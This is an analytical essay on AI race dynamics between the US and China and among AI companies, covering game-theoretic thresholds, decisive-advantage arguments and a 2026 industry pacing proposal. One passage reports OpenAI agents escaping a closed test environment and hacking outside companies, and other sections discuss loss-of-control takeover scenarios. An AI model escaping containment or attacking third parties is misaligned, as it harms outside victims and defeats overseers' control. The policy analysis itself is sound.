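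The Americans had verified, about as well as anyone could in wartime, that their rival was not in the race, but they did not slow down. They tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project at Los Alamos with the British team, worked on the bomb only because he thought Hitler might get one. He left at the end of 1944, after the head of his team told him that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. In an account published in 1985, he recalled asking his colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Others agreed with him but worried that leaving would hurt their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the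 project, saying at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

Rotblat was recalling Groves's remark forty years later, but the dates don't depend on his memory. They suggest that fear of Germany started the project but did not keep it going. By late 1944 the Americans had built the factories, so finishing cost little compared with starting. They were also still at war with Japan, which gave them a reason to continue other than greed or fear of another bomb. A racer may therefore be telling the truth about why it began and still carry on after that reason has gone.

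### Preparing for surprise

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, apply worst-case thinking to AI, but they focus mostly on events rather than rivals. They recall that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine all upset the plans of American presidents. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but had not planned for the worst that might result. AI may bring even greater surprises, including a deadly pandemic engineered with its help, and Chorev and Predd want plans ready for events that nobody can forecast.

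This is good advice, but it does not imply that the United States should race. None of their three examples was a race that Washington lost by moving too slowly. They also want steps that would "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", which is a different aim from reducing risk. A government that stockpiles vaccines, protects AI models from theft and decides in advance who may shut down a dangerous system is better prepared whether the danger comes from China, terrorists or an American laboratory. Training a more powerful model sooner helps mainly against a rival, and may make an accident at home more likely.

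McNamara's missile decisions show the same difference. Putting missiles in silos and on submarines protected the United States against a surprise attack, as did keeping a production line that could speed up. Buying hundreds more missiles also protected it, but frightened the Soviets. When a journalist told McNamara that the Soviets were starting to protect their own missile sites, he answered "thank God", because a side whose missiles would survive an attack has less reason to fire first. Similarly, it might be good news if a rival made its AI laboratories harder to sabotage.

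Some preparations are harder to classify. A reserve of computing power, like McNamara's spare production capacity, would let a country hold back now and catch up later if it had to. But a rival would see only a large number of chips, and might reasonably assume that the country was about to use them.

Planners can also avoid choosing a single worst case. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recommends a strategy that would hold up across several possible futures. Its test of success, however, is whether the United States keeps its advantage. A planner who uses that test has already ranked defeat among the worst outcomes, and may overlook a future in which the United States wins the race and then loses control of the AI it has built.

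### Two worst cases

Americans who feared a German bomb had one overwhelming danger in mind, so planning for the worst case gave them a clear course of action. AI developers face at least two dangers, losing to a rival and losing control of their AI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) compares AI with the bomb. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever before. Kennedy put the chance of disaster in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

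Maximin gives a clear answer only if one of the two dangers is left out.

| | Worst outcome if only defeat counts | Worst outcome if loss of control counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Race | A costly race that nobody wins | Loss of control |
| Hold back | Defeat | Defeat, or loss of control of the rival's AI |

In the middle column, racing is the better choice. In the last column, suppose that loss of control would be worse than defeat, and just as bad for everyone no matter who built the system. Holding back does not stop a rival from building a system it can't control, so both options have the same worst outcome and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

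The worst-case rule leads to racing only if the planner also assumes that defeat would be worse than loss of control, or that losing control of the country's own systems is too unlikely to count. It leads to restraint only if the planner assumes that the rival would also hold back or would keep control of whatever it built. Each of these assumptions is a judgment about values or probabilities, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

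In practice, planners often choose which bad outcomes to prepare for without saying so, by deciding which ones count as plausible. A planner who prepares for a 5 percent chance of a secret Chinese program but ignores a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is not planning for the worst case.

Expected value can break the tie. Suppose that the rival is certainly racing, that being left behind would do 40 units more harm than racing alongside it, and that loss of control would do 1,000 units of harm. Joining the race is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of losing control by less than 4 percentage points. If being left behind would do 400 units more harm, the limit rises to 40 points. A government that thinks it would be much more careful than its rival might expect to lower the danger by getting ahead, but it would need some evidence for that beyond its confidence in itself.

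## What defeat is thought to mean

How hard a frightened government races depends mostly on how bad it expects defeat to be, and people use "defeat" for very different losses. A country that loses a market can win its customers back with a better product. Losing a war is far worse, but West Germany and Japan were governing themselves again within about ten years of the 1945 surrenders. In a civilizational defeat, a society would permanently lose the power to decide how it lives and who governs it.

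The argument that fear drives the race depends on the assumption that second place would be irreversible. The worst that can happen to a company is bankruptcy, so a chief executive who talks about civilizational defeat is speaking for a country or for humanity.

### What each side says it could lose

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI in June 2026 (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was saying that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, and indicated that even America's large defense budget would not protect it. He described a lost war and hinted that the loss would be final, but he did not explain how AI would cause it. According to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter'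 if China wins the AI race*, he seemed to be answering Americans who object to data centers near their homes. A politician with that audience has a reason to make defeat sound total, whatever he believes.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much fuller account in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He thought the survival of the free world was at stake, and he explained why the loss would last. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with obedient robots and use AI to check every citizen for disloyalty, so no coup or uprising would ever remove him. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, later judged Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and the permanent dictatorship is a political forecast.

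Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also warns that AI could make repression possible without human enforcers. It describes two possible futures. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheap Chinese data centers spread through poorer countries, and Chinese hackers reach more of America's infrastructure. The United States would then lose a market and face a more dangerous rival, but it would not suffer a civilizational defeat, since its models would still be slightly better. Anthropic cautions against the word "race" because it wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

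Amodei had used stronger language in 2024. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as wanting democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He meant this as a hopeful future, but a Chinese general could reasonably read it as a plan for China's permanent defeat.

Chinese leaders can point to a defeat that has already happened. In the century after the First Opium War began in 1839, better-armed powers repeatedly invaded China, and a familiar Chinese lesson from that period is that backward countries get beaten. President Xi Jinping draws on the same fear in a 2018 speech, published in English as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*. In the Chinese text, he says that science and technology have never affected the country's fate so deeply, lists AI first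 among the new technologies, and complains that others still control the core technologies China needs. In 2024 he called high technology a "main battlefield" of great-power rivalry, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping calls for Chinese scientists to step up innovation*.

Chinese military writers apply the lesson to weapons. According to The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019), China's 2019 defense white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap, and accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority". In the army's newspaper, Xu and Yang (2020), in *管控好智能化风险*, wrote that no great power dares to fall behind its rivals in AI, so countries will take dangerous steps with systems they can't yet make reliable. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, although the motive they describe is fear.

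There is hope in the Chinese writing as well. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found that military theorists saw AI as a rare chance to leap past their adversaries, though they do not speak for the army. Victor Gao, of a Beijing think tank, said in 2026 that China would never allow any country to achieve "AI dominance" and that this was why it was pushing for AI leadership, according to NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI*. Fear of American dominance and the wish to lead therefore produce the same policy.

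The lesson about backward countries does not describe a permanent defeat, because China recovered. The lesson is a good reason to dread second place, but any argument that second place would last forever has to be based on the technology.

### From a small lead to a decisive one

A decisive strategic advantage would have to come about in four steps.

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The leader's small lead therefore grows.
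3. The leader turns its better AI into military power.
4. That power is enough to disarm rivals that have nuclear weapons.

Anthropic argues for the first two steps. A country with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and better models then help build their successors. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter export controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. The argument is plausible, but it also implies that AI researchers can't speed up progress without limit, since they too have to wait for experiments to run.

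Copying works against the second step. In September 2026, American security agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have stayed close partly by doing this and partly by getting around chip controls. Aschenbrenner feared a worse case, in which spies steal the weights of a model that can do AI research and could then begin their own rapid improvement at once.

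A lead can still be dangerous when rivals can copy the leader's models. Suppose a rival can always copy the newest model after three months. The lead then never exceeds three months, but if AI has made research ten times faster, the leader can make as much progress in that time as would previously have taken two and a half years.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give an advantage like that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology and destroyed its army in a 100-hour ground war. He also expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a little over ten times the normal speed. At ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead would give a 20-year advantage. A three-month lead would give the same advantage only if progress were eighty times the normal speed. He does think a lead of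 months might be decisive if AI improved very suddenly, because those months could separate human-level systems from far superior ones.

The third step, from better AI to military power, is where Anthropic and the defense scholars disagree most. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new targeting or hacking capability in "weeks, not years". Karl Mueller, a political scientist writing in Kreps and colleagues, assumes major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. Both could be right about different weapons. A government can use a model that finds software flaws as soon as it has one. A better design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained soldiers and, as James Fearon puts it in his chapter, thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

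A country with the best AI would not automatically have the strongest army, because armies take time to integrate new technology. China's army had not finished mechanizing in 2019, when foreign forces were already using more advanced information technology, according to the South China Morning Post. In the subtitle of *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wang, Lathrop and colleagues call integration the key to the army's AI goals. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by adopting them faster.

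Fearon objects mainly to the fourth step. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker has to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, and nobody can rehearse such an attack. Aschenbrenner imagines better sensors finding the submarines while millions of mouse-sized drones sabotage the rest. Fearon answers that the defender would adapt, and could add decoys, move its weapons at random or cut its command systems off from outside networks. One of his colleagues suggested that if AI made the oceans transparent, America, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in their own large lakes.

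Even a perfect missile defense might not protect an attacker, because a country can deliver a bomb without a missile. Fearon notes that smugglers get drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and could bring in small nuclear devices the same way. American missile defenses seem to have already encouraged Russia to develop a nuclear-powered torpedo. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's or China's, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. If Fearon is right, a country that fell far behind in AI could lose markets, influence and some disputed territory, but not its independence.

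His argument is weakest on timing and on threats that don't involve armies. He concedes that it would help a defender to have time to adjust, and a sudden leap might not leave enough. He also says little could be done against AI that could control people's minds, though he finds this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to make people distrustful rather than obedient. He adds that if we imagine AI with any power we like, racing for it makes no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

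Chinese scholars are also divided about how AI will affect nuclear risk. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, conclude that AI will strengthen the great powers' conventional forces without upsetting nuclear stability. Liu and Li (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, expect it to weaken nuclear deterrence and think America's military use of AI will push other countries to follow. Huang (2020), in *智能武器*, warns that the prospect of losing a war fought with AI could tempt a state to use tactical nuclear weapons. Fearon's reasoning implies the same danger, since a losing country that still has nuclear weapons can threaten to use them.

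The four steps can drive a race even if they are unlikely. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for war and peace than how close AGI really is.

### What the fear of defeat does to the threshold

The stag hunt described earlier had a suspicion threshold of about 5 percent. Changing the payoff for being left behind (S) or adding a penalty for loss of control changes this threshold a lot.

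| Assumption | T | R | P | S | Suspicion threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat costs little more than a race | −2 | 0 | −10 | −12 | 50% |
| The original example | −2 | 0 | −10 | −50 | About 5% |
| Defeat is ten times worse | −2 | 0 | −10 | −500 | About 0.4% |
| The original example, with a loss-of-control cost of 30 | −32 | 0 | −40 | −80 | About 44% |
| Defeat is ten times worse, with the same loss-of-control cost | −32 | 0 | −40 | −530 | About 6% |

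When S falls from −50 to −500, the threshold becomes 2/(2 + 490), so the government should hold back only if it is more than 99.6 percent sure that its rival is not racing. No inspector could promise that. Someone who believes in civilizational defeat can therefore be almost impossible to reassure, even if they are peaceful and rational.

The loss of 30 applies to every outcome in which anyone races, so the fear of being left behind stays at 40. But a government now loses 32 instead of 2 by racing against a peaceful rival, and the threshold rises to 32/72. A government with these payoffs could hold back despite considerable doubt about its rival.

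That result assumes the government fears its own AI as much as its rival's. If the government believed that only the rival's system could escape control, T would go back to −2 and the threshold to about 5 percent, however dangerous it thought the rival's system was. The example also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer doubled the danger, P would be −70 and the threshold would rise to 76 percent.

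The payoffs can also stand for probabilities. Suppose that lasting domination and loss of control would each lower a government's payoff by 1,000. Subtracting 30 for loss of control then means a 3 percent chance of losing control, and an S of −500 means a chance of a little under one half that being left behind would end in domination. If each of the four steps instead has only an even chance, independently of the others, domination has about a 6 percent chance and S is about −109. The threshold is then 2 percent if loss of control is left out and 24 percent if it is included. Doubts about the four steps therefore do little to reassure a government that ignores loss of control, but they matter a lot to one that takes it seriously.

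Whether the two disasters are equally bad is a question of values. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. People who consider domination worse than extinction would get a much lower threshold from the same facts.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman think that the belief in a decisive advantage defeats the case for racing. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other military, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous.

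The first danger is war. If an American project would soon leave China defenseless, Beijing would have reason to attack the data centers before it was finished, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped would not lead to nuclear war. America could avoid this risk only if China didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win. But if China didn't understand the stakes, it would not be racing, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety. America would also have to protect the project from theft to keep a lasting lead, but doing so would give China more reason to attack.

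Racing also makes losing control more likely. A lead becomes decisive only if AI improves too suddenly for rivals to respond, which would also leave the leader's own safety researchers very little time. If they failed, a system that could defeat every army on Earth would be out of control.

Finally, a country could win the race and still lose its freedom. The few people who controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. The robot police that Aschenbrenner fears in Beijing would work just as well for an American president, although Aschenbrenner hopes that America can rely on the wisdom of its founders. Americans could therefore suffer civilizational defeat, as defined here, at the hands of their own government.

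Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. The suspicion threshold is then 8/9, so a government should hold back unless it is at least about 89 percent sure that its rival is racing. They infer that even very imperfect inspections could work.

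The threshold is so high partly because Katzke and Futerman make being left behind only 1 point worse than both sides racing. People who want to race think the difference is enormous. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think it is small, since a race might also end in war or an uncontrolled AI, but those reasons depend on how likely these outcomes are, and they don't take a position on the likelihood of losing control.

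Another of their examples shows how the same dangers can lead to racing. Suppose America thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. If America considers these outcomes equally bad, it builds, because 10 percent is less than 20. An agreement would reverse this choice if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent. The example leaves out the risk that an American project would provoke China to attack or to start its own.

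### Does a lead buy time?

Those who want America to stay ahead reply that a lead is the best protection against an accident. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be unstable because either side could break out of it and reach superintelligence first. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could stop for, say, six months to make its systems safe, but would rush ahead if its lead were only two months. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models with fewer precautions and make governments afraid to regulate. It also points out that only 3 of China's 13 leading laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and expects Beijing to cooperate more readily on safety if America is far ahead.

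A lead is a good answer to the danger of losing control, provided the leader really does slow down. It doesn't answer the danger of war, because a longer lead gives the country behind more reason to fear it. Katzke and Futerman would accept a general American advantage in technology, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence. But if Anthropic is right to expect transformative AI by 2028, Chinese leaders would have little time to find out which of the two they were facing.

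America's lead is also shorter than two years. Tests in 2026 put Chinese models months behind, so a six-month pause could erase most or all of that lead. Anthropic, the leading American company, has an even smaller lead over its domestic rivals and would probably fall behind OpenAI during such a pause, long before any Chinese company caught up.

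## Companies: fear of rivals or commercial interest

An executive who says that a worse company will win unless theirs hurries may be describing a real fear or making an excuse. Public statements are weak evidence of which it is, since the speaker gains if people believe them. Private letters written before there was much money to make are better evidence, and a lawsuit has made some of OpenAI's public.

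### Companies founded to get there first

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. He thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing it. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December as a nonprofit.

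In February 2016, in an exchange about how much OpenAI should pay researchers, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that he was willing to pay whatever it took to hire the best. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, so he knew it better than most outsiders, and he was afraid of what its leaders would do if they won. The following year two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, cited the same fear in objecting to Musk's bid for control of a planned for-profit company. They reminded him that he was worried about DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, creating an "AGI dictatorship", and said they did not want a structure that would let Musk create one.

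Fear of Google also helped turn OpenAI into a business. In December 2018 Musk wrote that without far more resources OpenAI had no chance of mattering next to Google, and that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm a few months later. To attract investors, it had to offer them a return. It capped that return at 100 times their money, partly because a company that built superhuman AI first might gain almost unlimited market power, as American Affairs explains. The founders also thought about their own money. In a private journal from 2017, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

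These papers came out because Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued in 2024 and accused Altman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. Each side chose documents that helped its case, so the papers are not a fair sample of what the founders wrote. In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors therefore never considered whether the founders had broken their promises in order to enrich themselves, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Musk had by then founded a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a rival, according to The Next Web's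 *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. In the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, the company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave the field to others. This is nearly the argument of Altman's email, except that OpenAI is now one of the companies to worry about. Existing companies gained another competitor to fear when Google's rivals founded OpenAI, when OpenAI's critics founded Anthropic, and when Musk founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI.

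Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's purpose differently, as a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company would succeed and its rivals would have to copy its good habits to keep their staff and customers. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but admits that the method works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies that Anthropic's racing leads others to race as well, and that a company could set a good example from second place.

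In a 2023 pitch to investors, obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This is the belief in irreversible defeat, applied to a market. The same prediction would both frighten a founder and persuade an investor to put in money now.

Larger companies talk about the same fear in terms of spending. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that the risk was higher on the other side. Both chose the mistake they would regret less. Pichai had good reason to, because Google can use spare data centers for its other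 businesses. Both arguments apply whenever a company could miss a large market, even without a hostile government or a reckless competitor.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures for them. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Time reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Investors also put $30 billion into the company that February.

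Other companies' safety policies already took rivals into account. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures in its own framework may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, because one company's precautions protect the public little if the rest have none.

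Either fear or profit would lead a company to want these clauses. A greedy company would want a way out of its safeguards, and a company that fears a careless rival would see no reason to hold back once that rival has gone ahead, since the danger then exists anyway.

The details of OpenAI's clause slightly favor fear as the explanation. Before using it, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A company that only wanted an excuse would have left these conditions out, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. All these policies let a company do less when its rivals do less. According to Time, Anthropic's also commits it to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts. A company that preferred mutual restraint would lose nothing by accepting both terms, though a commitment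 to match rivals' safety work does not require a company to stop when they stop.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that if there were systems to verify what other companies were doing, it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as other leading developers verifiably did the same. That is the preference of a player in a stag hunt. The offer commits Anthropic to little for now, because nobody has built the verification systems, which would have to cover companies in several countries. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a legal obstacle as well. American antitrust law treats an agreement among competitors to limit their output as illegal, usually without considering the reasons for it. The features that would make a pause work, such as binding commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence a plaintiff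 would need. Courts may be unsympathetic to a safety defense, since the Supreme Court once rejected one from engineers who had banned competitive bidding.

The companies' lawyers could advise against signing a pact even if every chief executive wanted one, so the absence of a pact does not prove that the companies are greedy.

### The September proposal

Pressure for a slowdown had been building all summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By the end of the month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international way of slowing development. They wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs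 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped with the petition's wording.

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had thought slowing down made little sense, but he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He believed that even an extra year or two, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the danger. But he argued that American companies could slow only by as much as their lead over China, or unrestrained Chinese projects would pull ahead.

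Amodei's rivals answered the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Within an hour Musk, whose AI company was now part of SpaceX, posted "Dario is right". Altman agreed an hour and a half later that "we need to pace the frontier". He also promised to let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic was doing. That evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In July he had proposed a standards body that would test models before release and might one day coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

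A greedy company could easily agree to a joint slowdown, hoping that only the others would keep their word. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, therefore dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the proposal for a joint slowdown was an attempt to capture regulators or an election trick.

Sacks's test can't distinguish fear of rivals from commercial interest, because a company driven by either would fail it. A company that fears its rivals won't stop alone, since being the only one to stop is the outcome it fears most. If a company did slow down alone, that would show that it feared its rivals less than it worried about AI, or that it lost little by slowing down.

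Some companies took steps alone. OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman said the work did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That delay probably cost its investors something, though selling shares during a safety scandal might have been difficult anyway.

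### The companies that objected

Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejected an industry-wide slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so every laboratory already has a strong reason to make its models behave (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, for safety reasons without asking anyone else to do the same. Huang said that companies should stop when a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

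Zuckerberg's argument applies to some dangers better than others. Customers will abandon an agent that ignores them, but OpenAI's runaway agents harmed other companies rather than their prospective customers. He also mentions legal liability, which would help when victims can sue and the company can pay. Neither the market nor the courts would help much after a loss of control on the scale that worries Amodei.

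Both men had a great deal to lose from a slowdown. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had just doubled to $96.2 billion, $89 billion of it from data centers, according to *Meta und NVIDIA gegen KI-Bremse* (2026). Nvidia sells to nearly all the companies in the race, so it benefits whoever wins, and fear of a rival laboratory can't explain its position. Observator News' *Meta şi Nvidia fac front comun* reports that Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and that Zuckerberg had already said in August that no rule should delay American models by even a month.

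The companies that agreed to slow down also had commercial reasons to do so. If every company slows equally, the leaders stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, wrote that preserving a commercial advantage "is not a safety objective". He supported outside evaluations but not limits that the leading companies negotiate among themselves. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called the pacing campaign a "ninja move", according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026).

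Musk's support is harder to explain this way, because his company was behind Anthropic and OpenAI and a freeze would keep it there. But International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic was renting a large amount of data center capacity from him. He had also signed a call for a pause in 2023, the year he founded xAI, so signing did not stop him from racing.

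Commercial position therefore predicts most of the replies, but it is a weaker predictor of Amodei's limit for China and of the steps that companies took without an agreement.

### What happened after September

Anthropic did the most in public. It put off pretraining its next model until January and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. It transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it also began a trial in which a new model that advances the frontier can't help improve the next generation until 14 days after its training ends, with safety research exempt.

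Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter of that. If the company cared only about the danger from its own models, it would presumably wait the full time now. The gap is a rough measure of how much safety it gives up because of fear of falling behind or commercial interest in not falling behind, but it doesn't show how much is due to each.

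The cost of these steps is also uncertain. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, and both it and OpenAI kept releasing their best models during the autumn. Both companies say that pacing means a moderate speed. Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. One day's price in a volatile first week of trading proves little, but investors did not treat the delay as a serious sacrifice.

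In September several large AI stocks fell by 4 to 8 percent after his first essay. The analyst Gene Munster thought this was an overreaction, and compared the likely slowdown to a car going from 200 miles an hour to 195.

So far, the episode shows that leading companies will accept inspections and make modest sacrifices when their rivals promise to do the same. It has not shown whether any of them would make a large sacrifice, because nobody has offered them a binding limit.

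### Selling the race with China

The strongest case for commercial interest comes from what companies have told Washington about China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, published a study of this in April 2026 with Shakeel Hashim and two others. They traced how American technology companies had used the race with China since 2017, when Beijing announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and which policies the companies sought at the time. One of the co-authors described the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

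The examples are specific:

- In 2018 Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square to charm the Chinese government.
- Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending America on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The day after attending Donald Trump's second inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War".
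- Palantir, whose chief executive said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would, won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the free world's survival was at stake, soon launched an investment fund that mostly buys energy, chip and data center companies. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

Companies have also invoked China to get lighter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and similar language from Google. Ó hÉigeartaigh had concluded earlier that the story of China racing to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports his view that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

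A history like this can show who told a story, when, and what they gained, but not whether they believed it or whether Washington would have been less worried without them. Historians are also less likely to notice companies that lobbied without mentioning China, or that warned about China and got nothing. The Transformer article accepts that some of the people involved are "true believers". Politicians also needed little prompting. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that both industry witnesses and senators often invoked national rivalry in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024.

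Companies also use the rivalry with China to argue for different policies. Amodei uses the danger from China to argue for stricter controls on chips, which would cost Nvidia sales. Huang uses American leadership to argue for openly available models, and persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter saying so, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). If China were only an excuse, we would expect each company to cite it to support the policy that suits its business, and that is roughly what has happened. But a sincere person whose salary depends on chips may also come to see the danger in a way that favors selling them.

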